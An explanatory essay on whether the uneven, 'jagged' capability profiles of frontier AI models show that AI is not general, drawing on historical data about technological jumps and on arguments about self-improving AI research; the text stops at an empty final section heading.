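# Jagged AI capabilities as evidence about whether AI is general

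## What a jagged capability profile is, and the argument drawn from it

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given date, do well on some very hard tasks and poorly on others that most people find easy. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of research-level mathematics problems.

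The same model is less dependable on questions about pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 short questions that need no special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers gave each variant to each model several times. GPT-6 Astra's average chance of getting all sixteen attempts at a family right, four at each variant, was 92.5% for families on mathematics and symbol handling and 73.9% for those on vision.

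On a single try, GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly, while individual human testers, who saw only the original question in each family, answered 90.8% correctly. So the model can nearly always do these tasks, but not consistently. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so models make mistakes more often on this test than in ordinary use. But across 19 categories of question, those that people found hard tended to be easy for models (the rank correlation was −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest categories for people.

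### Jaggedness, and where the word comes from

A capability profile is a model's scores across a set of different tasks or abilities. The profile is jagged when the model does well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find no harder.

People are part of this definition, and it would make little sense without them. A score of 98% on one test and 74% on another might only mean that the second test is harder for everyone. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, point out that humans are uneven too, since nobody is equally good at everything. They therefore count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern, and as jagged only so far as it departs from that pattern. To put a number on the departure, they convert each of the model's scores into a distance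 from the human average:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / standard deviation of human scores

A *z* of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. The researchers cap *z* at a limit such as 3 so that one extremely superhuman result does not outweigh the rest. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these capped *z* values across all tasks.

Morris and colleagues give an example, meant only as an illustration, using an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives a *z* of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, for a *z* of −1.02. The index for these two tasks is 1.5. Only the competition average comes from expert humans. Compared with ordinary adults,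 the model would have a higher *z* in mathematics and so would come out as more jagged. The index therefore depends heavily on the human baseline, the human scores with which the model is compared.

The observation that AI capabilities are uneven is much older than the word "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers need relatively little computation for reasoning, which people find hard, but a great deal for perception, which people find effortless. This is Moravec's paradox, and it suggests that machines will have more trouble with perception than with reasoning. That prediction has been only partly right. Morris and colleagues recount that in 2020 the language model GPT-3 coped with complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, the first thing computers did well. Perception, however, is again a weakness. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong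 answers that Kelly and colleagues collected.

"Jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight co-authors posted a working paper on an experiment with management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that look about as difficult but are beyond its reach. A worker therefore cannot tell from how difficult a task looks whether AI can do it.

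Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, applied the adjective to the models themselves rather than to the boundary of their abilities. In a post of 25 July 2024, he used "jagged intelligence" to describe the odd fact that models could solve complex mathematics problems but still fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy cheerfully admitted that he might have come across it before.

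The word has since spread well beyond researchers. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), a newspaper article from April, describes a software engineer in Sri Lanka who asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive when taking a car to a repair shop 50 metres away. The chatbots advised walking. AI companies also use the term about their own products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven, is subtitled "The jagged frontier".

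### Three meanings of "general"

Whether a model with a jagged profile is general depends on what "general" means, and people who write about AI use the word in at least three ways.

One meaning of generality is breadth, the range of tasks that a single system can attempt with some success. A chess program has almost none, while a chatbot that translates, writes code and reads charts has a great deal, even if it does some of these poorly. Morris and colleagues describe generality as a "floor", which is close to breadth but adds a standard. They consider the level a system reaches across all abilities, including its weakest, so exceptional new performance in one ability does not raise the floor.

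People can also use "general" to mean that a system has a broad range of abilities, all at roughly the same level relative to humans. This uniform generality doesn't depend on how high that level is. A system that is equally bad at every task scores 0 on the jaggedness index, and so does one that is equally superhuman at every task.

In the third meaning, a system's abilities have a shared cause, so whatever improves one improves the others. Karpathy had this in mind when he contrasted AI with the human brain, whose many abilities, in the words Metz quotes, are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together" from birth to adulthood. In test results, a shared cause would tend to appear as a common factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

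A system can have one of these kinds of generality without the others. The four systems in the table are invented. A score of 50 represents a typical adult, and each cell shows an early version's score followed by its successor's.

| System | Proofs | Programming | Counting objects | Broad? | Equal level (successor)? | Rise together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 → 80 | 50 → 70 | 20 → 40 | Yes | No | Yes |
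| B | 60 → 70 | 35 → 70 | 10 → 70 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 50 → 70 | 50 → 70 | cannot attempt | No | Yes, where it works | Yes |
| D | 60 → 90 | 50 → 50 | 20 → 25 | Yes | No | No |

The early versions of A and D have exactly the same jagged profile, so someone who tested both at that point could not tell that A's abilities would rise together while D's would change independently. B's abilities, unlike A's, improved by unequal amounts and ended up perfectly level, as might happen if engineers had repaired each weakness separately. C's abilities match and move together, but it has too few of them to count as general in the sense of breadth.

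Even the last column isn't conclusive. Abilities that rise together are evidence of a shared cause, but A's scores would look the same if its developers had happened to improve three unrelated abilities at the same pace.

### How often technologies have jumped

The third meaning matters for forecasting. If one improvement can lift every ability, then AI as a whole might leap ahead of its past trend. If each ability has to be improved separately, a leap in one wouldn't improve the rest. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has looked at how often leaps happened in other technologies to get a starting estimate for AI, which evidence about AI itself could then raise or lower. It did this partly because a sudden leap would probably be more disruptive and dangerous than steady progress, and more likely to shift power from one party to another.

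AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group revised substantially until April 2020, explains the method. Each case needs a progress metric, a quantity such as travel speed or chess rating that tracks a technology's improvement. The researchers gathered old figures for the metric and worked out its past rate of progress, usually treating it as a straight line or an exponential curve. Then they asked how many years early each new data point had arrived. For a straight line the sum is simple:

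years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) / past gain per year − years since the last value

Suppose a metric was at 600 five years ago and rising by 2 a year, and an invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention puts the metric 95 years ahead of trend.

A discontinuity is an advance that puts a metric many years ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts recorded discontinuities of more than ten years and called those of a century or more "large". It also labelled some "robust", based on a subjective judgement that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

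Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the findings. The opening of the piece speaks of 37 trends, while its summary and the project's main page count 38. Ten events clearly put some metric more than a century ahead:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of short messages
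- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a single span
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, in altitude
- the first nuclear weapons, in explosive power for a given weight
- the first intercontinental missiles, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic compound that superconducts at over 90 kelvin, in the temperature of superconduction

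Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Only five of these were robust, with jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends so unclear that the departures did not seem remarkable.

Large, robust jumps were therefore rare, with about a 0.1% chance of one per trend per year. But when they occurred, they supplied on average about 14% of all the progress in a trend.

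The researchers looked for cases that sounded like sudden progress and offered a bounty for suggestions, so these frequencies don't represent technologies picked at random. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound, although it warns that it followed some metrics for only short periods and may have missed jumps in the rest of their history. The size of a jump can also depend heavily on which curve one expects progress to follow. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if one expects ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But warships of the period were growing faster, along a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

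Two of the trends came from AI: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image-labelling contest that the neural network AlexNet entered in 2012. Neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. Two is a small number, as Grace says, and each metric tracks a single skill.

A jump is always relative to a particular metric, and the same invention can be a huge leap on one and hardly an advance on another. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. One way to rate an explosive is by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, that figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached around 4,500, which AI Impacts estimates was about 7,000 years of progress at once. But they were extremely expensive. The Manhattan Project, which developed them, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.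 AI Impacts found no clear improvement over ordinary explosives in explosive power per dollar, though it considers the evidence weak.

The telegraph is a more familiar example. For a 140-character message, the first transatlantic cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in speed. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

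Gradual progress on some metrics sometimes produced a jump on another. Aeroplanes got faster and flew farther for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could cross it without stopping. In 1919 one did, at about four times the average speed of the fastest liner. Grace found that jumps were most common in metrics that covered just one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those metrics averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less robust ones, compared with 0.7 for the others.

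### The argument in five steps

One can argue from the jagged profiles and this history that AI is another technology of the familiar sort and will probably progress like one. The version of the argument given here is a reconstruction, and few authors accept every step.

1. The capability profiles of frontier models are jagged.
2. A uniformly general technology would not have jagged profiles.
3. So AI is not uniformly general.
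4. Technologies that are not uniformly general advance metric by metric.
5. So the low historical rate of jumps applies to AI.

Step 1 is an empirical claim, supported by results like those of Kelly and colleagues. Step 2 is close to a definition, because uniform generality means having abilities at about the same level relative to people. Step 4 generalises from cases like the bomb and the telegraph, where a great leap on one metric did not produce leaps on others. The conclusion places AI in a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. Here the class consists of ships, bridges, explosives and the rest of AI Impacts' collection. If AI belongs in this class, a leap of a century's progress on any one metric is unlikely in any one year, and a leap on all of them at once is much less likely. The first three steps concern how abilities compare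 at a single date, and the last two concern how they change over time.

Several authors hold parts of this argument. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of general reasoning, comes closest to its opening steps. He told Metz that "AI does not have general intelligence" but has "a lot of different skills". (At the time, the leading systems were failing Chollet's newest test, ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI has since reported a score of 99.9% on it for GPT-6 Astra.) Chollet doesn't mention the historical rate of jumps in those remarks. AI Impacts supplies that rate and proposes it as a baseline for AI, but without appealing to jaggedness. Morris and colleagues accept the first step outright and expect AI's profile to stay jagged, but they still think it makes sense to talk of general AI, because they take generality to depend on how high the profile's floor is.

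## The case that AI advances one ability at a time

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examines whether some metric will jump far ahead of its trend around the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.

Such leaps have been rare historically, so the group presumes that one near AGI is unlikely too, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects one. It then examines eleven arguments that AGI is different and finds none convincing, although it calls the question open.

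The presumption covers only metrics that already have a trend. When a factory makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts leaves out such cases because every new product has one and they seldom matter. If AGI brought a wholly new trait that could transform the economy, AI Impacts argues, the trait would also show up in older, broader metrics, such as how well firms turn resources into profit, and leaps in those would be surprising.

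In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) did not find any of the collected arguments very compelling. But many people who had thought about the question gave a substantial probability to one project suddenly pulling far ahead, so Grace concluded that the collection was probably missing something.

### Why machines might not overtake people all at once

One of the eleven arguments concerns a "human-competition threshold". Smooth technical progress can have sudden effects, as when boats improve gradually until one can reach the next island, and matching human ability could be a similar threshold. A machine slightly worse than people at everything might be worth little, since employers can hire people instead, while one slightly better than people could replace them everywhere.

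AI Impacts replies that people differ in skill, so there is no single human level to pass. Even when a machine is compared with one particular person, "the human-vs.-machine differential will vary by task".

Jagged profiles are good evidence for this reply. As an example with invented figures, suppose a system has ten abilities, each measured on a scale where a typical adult scores 50, and each improves by 4 points a year.

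| Ability | Score now | Reaches human level in | Abilities at human level by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 46 | year 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Translation | 42 | year 2 | 2 of 10 |
| Programming | 38 | year 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Summarising reports | 34 | year 4 | 4 of 10 |
| Diagnosing illness | 30 | year 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Drafting contracts | 26 | year 6 | 6 of 10 |
| Negotiating | 22 | year 7 | 7 of 10 |
| Reading diagrams | 18 | year 8 | 8 of 10 |
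| Running a long project | 14 | year 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Counting objects | 10 | year 10 | 10 of 10 |

This system never goes from being worse than people at everything to being better at everything in a single year. If all ten abilities had started at 30, they would all have reached 50 in year 5, and the threshold argument would have been right. Economists already watch for this kind of uneven transition. Metz reported in April 2026 that entry-level programmers had reason to worry about their jobs, while the effect on other work was much less clear.

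However, the ten abilities in the table rise in perfect step. The reply to the threshold argument needs only that their levels differ, not that they improve separately. So it offers no protection against a leap that lifts everything: a new version that added 40 points to each ability would bring all ten to human level or beyond on the same day. The spread also shrinks if progress is fast:

years from first ability to last = gap between strongest and weakest / points gained per year

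The 36-point gap in the table would take nine years to close at 4 points a year but only one year at 36 points a year.

A further difficulty is that a job needing all ten abilities might change suddenly, because the machine can't do it alone until year 10, and by then it is far better than people at most of them. AI Impacts discusses this under the heading "Uneven skills". It thinks such jobs usually won't change suddenly, because people can use the machine's strengths while covering for its weaknesses. Drivers, for instance, had computer navigation long before cars could drive themselves. But the group admits that this doesn't work for every strength. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives unsafely.

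### Hanson: intelligence as many tools

The table doesn't show whether a leap in all ten abilities at once is likely. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that it isn't. His main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who described a scenario known as "foom", in which one AI system rapidly becomes vastly more capable by improving itself. Hanson takes "intelligence" to mean how well something does on average across many mental tasks, so in his view there is no single place to improve it.

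In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson argues that most of the value in industry, in education and in what firms know lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. He expects minds to be similar, with "many not-fully-general tools" accounting for most of what they can do. An innovation usually improves one tool by some percentage, so if most tools are a small part of the whole, most innovations will add only a little to it.

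How much each piece adds depends on how many there are. If intelligence consisted of 100,000 pieces of equal value, each would supply 0.001% of the total. If there were ten, each would supply a tenth, and progress would come in large jumps. So Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky is largely about whether intelligence is simple. Hanson suspects that people who think it is are generalizing from subjects like mathematics, where a few elegant ideas seem to explain a great deal.

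Hanson's evidence comes mostly from outside AI. Records of the best locomotive at each date, going back to about 1800, show fairly smooth improvement. Citations are distributed among papers in much the same way in every academic field, including mathematics, and the most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of them. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was something of a lump, but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

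Citations are an indirect measure because they show how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improved any system. Hanson's forecast in the same interview, that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, also looks poor now that models help solve famous problems in mathematics. But that was mainly a mistake about speed, since many small improvements can add up quickly if enough people or machines are making them.

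Hanson's account also allows for abilities that vary together. Most mental tasks use many tools at once, so two tasks will usually share some. If there were 100 tools whose quality varied independently across systems, and each task relied equally on 50 of them picked at random, any two tasks would share about 25. The correlation between systems' scores on those two tasks would be about 0.5. A statistician would find a common factor in such scores, even though no single ability produced it.

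Large language models have not changed Hanson's mind. In a later post, *Foom Update*, he granted that they showed "impressive performance on an impressively wide range of tasks", and that a system's basic design seemed to make a substantial difference. But he wrote that this difference was not obviously larger than in earlier AI, and that the best systems were not much better than their nearest rivals.

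### Drexler: AI as many services

Hanson asks how big the steps of progress are, while Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much a single system would do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of AI as a growing set of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client. He expected that services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design could be "substantially distinct computational systems", each of which would call on narrower services.

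In this picture, the whole collection of systems is general because it includes the service of developing new services, so no single system has to be. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from a January 2019 talk, summarizes the idea as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI".

Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already being good at something. The two usually go together in humans, but engineers routinely separate them in AI. Even a perfectly general learning method "would enable but not entail the learning of any particular competence", because time, data and computing power are limited. This is perhaps the best reason to expect AI to advance one ability at a time even if a single method underlies all of it, since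 someone still has to supply what the method needs to learn each ability.

Drexler still warned that AI capabilities could advance "surprisingly rapidly". If AI can gradually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, and each one it takes over speeds up the rest. Ships and bridges never sped up the design of their successors in this way, so one can accept that abilities come separately and still reject the last step of the argument from jaggedness, which applies the low historical rate of jumps to AI. AI Impacts gives less weight to such feedback, which it considers common and very rarely strong enough to dominate, but it would reconsider if quantitative models suggested very fast growth.

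Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) notes that Drexler's argument is about the lumpiness of tasks, while Hanson's own is about the lumpiness of innovation. A smartphone is very lumpy in tasks, since one device is a camera, a map and a telephone, but it developed through thousands of modest innovations.

Events have gone against Drexler on tasks, since a single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, quoted in Hanson's post, argued that systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems that people have divided into parts. He expected a single general agent eventually to outperform a collection of services at most tasks. Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to do such work, but notes that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs. The success of general models doesn't undermine Hanson's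 claim about innovation, because a product that does everything can still improve in small steps.

### Mitchell: failures unlike human ones

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that language models fail in ways that are unpredictable and unlike human failures, and that these failures have persisted as the models have improved. In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but Mitchell writes that this does not hold for AI.

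In one word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, and the size of those five doesn't affect the total. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this one. Those models are now old, but in 2026 tests, Kelly and colleagues found that much stronger models still performed inconsistently on close variants of a question.

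Mitchell concludes that whatever internal models of the world these systems have "are not like ours", and warns that benchmark scores often exaggerate what AI can do. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data.

The essay takes no position on whether AI will progress in jumps. Mitchell reports that some scholars call AI a "normal technology", but they mean that its effects on society will develop over time, as those of printing did. On AI and "Jagged Intelligence", a post in Mitchell's newsletter, explains that the journal, not Mitchell, chose the essay's title over "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

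Mitchell's observations give limited support to the case for separate abilities. If skill at one task doesn't predict skill at a similar one, a single general ability is unlikely to explain both. But in some of the examples, a model solves a problem in one wording and fails in another. This shows that the model is unreliable at one ability, which is little evidence about whether its abilities improve together from one version to the next.

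### One release, hundreds of scores

The comparison with earlier technologies is weakest in how many things a single advance improves. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* records that the *Great Eastern* leapt ahead in both tonnage and displacement, but both measure a ship's size. The ship's business didn't improve to match. According to Grace, it apparently never filled its cargo holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The transatlantic cable of 1858 was a huge advance in the speed of short messages, but it lasted only six weeks, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

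Researchers can score one language model on hundreds of metrics, from proofs to medical questions, and a new release often moves many of them together. This correlation greatly affects the forecast. AI Impacts' history suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year that any given trend makes a large, robust jump. If ten metrics are independent, the chance that all ten jump in the same year is one in 10³⁰. If one cause drives all ten and they always jump together, the chance is one in a thousand. The historical rate describes trends one at a time, so we can't use it to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

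It also cannot capture a jump in breadth, because each of the two AI trends behind it tracks a single skill. AI Impacts considered AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, which some people regarded as a leap in the range of games one system could play. The group had not investigated the claim and wondered whether anyone had been trying to increase that range. If researchers had been, and the leap was real, AI Impacts would think further leaps around AGI more likely. Language models raise the same question about breadth on a much larger scale.

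Defenders of the separate-abilities view can reply that a single release may combine many separate improvements. A carmaker may launch a model with better brakes, a better engine and a better radio on the same day, though three different teams did the work. Mitchell notes that a language model needs additional training before it can hold a conversation, write code or reason through hard mathematics. If a developer does all of that training between one version and the next, the scores will rise together without a shared cause.

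The hundreds of metrics may also measure a narrower range of abilities than their number suggests. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that AI is jagged because it lacks a training signal for brain functions that are hard to infer from behaviour alone, such as episodic memory and awareness of one's own thinking. The paper presents evidence that current benchmarks are heavily weighted towards abilities AI has already mastered and leave these functions largely unmeasured. If so, many benchmarks that rise together could be measuring much the same thing.

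To separate the two explanations, researchers could take two copies of one model, give only one of them extra training in, say, programming, and test both on areas the training left out, such as contract law and negotiation. If abilities depend on work done for each area, the trained copy should improve at programming and hardly anywhere else. If they share a cause, some of the gain should appear in the other areas. Researchers could also enlarge the underlying model, keep the training for each area the same, and see whether scores rise even where nobody had tried to raise them. Both experiments would need new questions, because the models might already have seen the answers to old ones, as GPT-4 probably had.

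In the 2019 interview, Hanson said examples of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would count against the view that progress comes in small pieces. Hanson has also suggested testing this view by checking whether citations in recent machine-learning research are unusually concentrated on a few papers. That would help show whether a few ideas dominate the field, but not whether one idea improves many abilities.

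AI abilities could well come partly from a shared core and partly from training in each area. In that case, the useful measure would be how much extra work each new ability takes. If that amount stays high, AI will keep advancing roughly one ability at a time. If it keeps falling, or if AI systems take over the work themselves, as Drexler expected, abilities that developers add separately could still arrive almost together.

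## The case that the unevenness is temporary

Many people accept that today's models are jagged but expect the jaggedness to stop mattering soon. Some think it will fade as AI improves. Others expect the change to come from more computing power, from AI systems that do AI research, or from a missing ingredient that would make a system general all at once. These reasons are largely independent, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

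### Outgrowing the human level

AI could overtake people at everything even if its relative strengths and weaknesses stay the same. Tomas Pueyo made this point in a diagram that spread widely on X. Ethan Mollick discusses the diagram in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing. Pueyo argues that human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability is growing fast, so even if AI is always relatively bad at some things, it will one day do those better than any human too. Mollick's example is running a vending machine, which AI did badly at the time.

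To see how the unevenness could be temporary, suppose people score 50 at both proofs and shopkeeping, and each new version of an AI system scores twice as high as the last at both.

| Version | Proofs | Shopkeeping | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 3 to 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 120 | 40 | 3 to 1 | 80 |
| 3 | 240 | 80 | 3 to 1 | 160 |

By version 3 the system beats people at both tasks. The ratio between its two scores is the same as at the start, and the gap has quadrupled. How long people keep their advantage depends only on the weaker score:

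doublings needed = log₂(human score / AI's weakest score)

Here that is log₂(50/20), or about 1.3 doublings. The system's lead in proofs makes no difference.

Whether version 3 counts as jagged depends on the measure. Suppose the standard deviation among people is 10 points. On Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index, which caps each ability's score at 3, versions 1 and 2 both score 2. Version 3 scores 0 because both its abilities have reached the cap, so the 160-point gap between them no longer counts.

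Pueyo's argument assumes very little about why the scores rise. The two scores could double for unrelated reasons, so someone who shares Hanson's view of intelligence as many separate tools could accept the argument, provided people keep improving all the tools.

Mollick doubts that proviso. Language models don't permanently remember new tasks and learn from them as people do. He cites a group of scientists who mapped AI's abilities and found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory. AI companies are working on the problem, which may be harder than they expect. He also reproduces two drawings by Colin Fraser in which AI reaches far past people in some directions but never covers the human range in others. If Fraser's drawings are closer to the truth, people will keep some work that AI cannot do. The arithmetic above would not close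 such a gap where a system lacks an ability altogether, because doubling a score of zero leaves it at zero.

### More computing power

Pueyo's picture assumes that every ability will keep growing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason to expect this in June 2024. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his long essay Situational Awareness, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3.2-fold) a year, and more efficient algorithms were adding about as much again. The two multiply to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over the four years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2027. Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work.

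Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a smart high-schooler. He argues that another leap of the same size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The best-known chart in his essay plots GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a rising line, with stages of schooling as labels, and extends the line to an automated AI researcher. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner calls it the clearest example of someone expecting today's jaggedness to go away.

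The line on this chart has no jumps, so Aschenbrenner could accept AI Impacts' finding that sudden leaps are rare and still deny that AI advances one ability at a time. In his argument, a single input, computing power, raises all abilities.

As of December 2026, the forecast has a year left to run, and reviews of the essay as a whole are mixed. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a March forum post for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, found that revenue was the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best figure by March was $60 billion. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), published in June, graded eight major predictions. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two were open and two were too early to grade.

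The chart has predicted the amount of progress better than how evenly it would be spread across abilities. A high-school student can still do what a preschooler can, so one label is enough to describe a child's abilities, but not those of GPT-6 Astra, which is more dependable at mathematics than at counting coffee mugs. Calling GPT-4 a smart high-schooler assumed the same evenness that the chart seemed to predict. More computing power may well raise every ability, but not necessarily to the same level.

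### AI that repairs its own weak points

Human researchers currently find out what a model does badly and look for ways to fix it. If AI could do their job, it could work on its own weaknesses, and much faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came round to this idea during 2026. Patel (2025) had complained in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, subtitled "moderately bearish in the short term", that AI companies were building skills into their models one after another, which would make little sense if a human-like learner were close. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

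Part of the evidence is that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

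Patel also draws an analogy with mathematics, where AI has made great progress on tasks whose results a computer can check. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians prove conjectures as a means to understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe works, which they can measure. Trying vast numbers of ideas from neighbouring fields might therefore be an excellent way to improve AI. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks its inventors could have developed it two years earlier because the main ingredients already existed.

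This explains how AI might get better at AI research, but not why its other weaknesses would disappear. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says GPT-6 is still "narrow intelligence" because it can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't work as Patel's video editor. Yet Patel argues that it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, because advances in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models also proved useful elsewhere.

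Patel also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, working with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, work that doesn't take an expert in law or medicine. This partly answers Drexler's point that a general learning method still needs someone to supply the material for each ability. If supplying that material is itself AI research, AI could take over that work too.

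Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, thinks this skips the hard part, which is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't cheat on, and then finding suitable data, before anyone can improve a score. Patel answers that good measures of general progress exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This answer is reasonable for learning in general but weaker for an ability such as negotiating, unless improvements in general learning carry over to it, which people who believe in separate abilities deny.

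AI could also repair its weaknesses one by one. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that builds practice environments for AI. A company picks a narrow task, such as buying a foreign firm with borrowed money, and hires an expert to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these environments, and AI agents increasingly help make them. AI still gains abilities one at a time this way, though very fast, and invertedpassion expects even the resulting superintelligence to be jagged.

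Other critics doubt the speed. In a debate on 27 November 2026 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said the disagreement is mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to make still better AI, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak, puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance at more than 50% and expects that once AI research is fully automated, limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly".

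METR measured a doubling of speed on well-scoped tasks at one company. Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the six from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 in 2026, which would be about six times the average pace of those years. Ten years of progress in six months would be twenty times the normal pace. A doubling within a year is strong evidence that the feedback is real, but it doesn't show how far the feedback will go.

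Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has commented on Anthropic's figures, expects no sudden break even if AI automates every task that people can specify, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. He notes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers. If AI research is similar, AI may be weak at the work it would need to do to fix its other weaknesses.

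### Generality as a threshold

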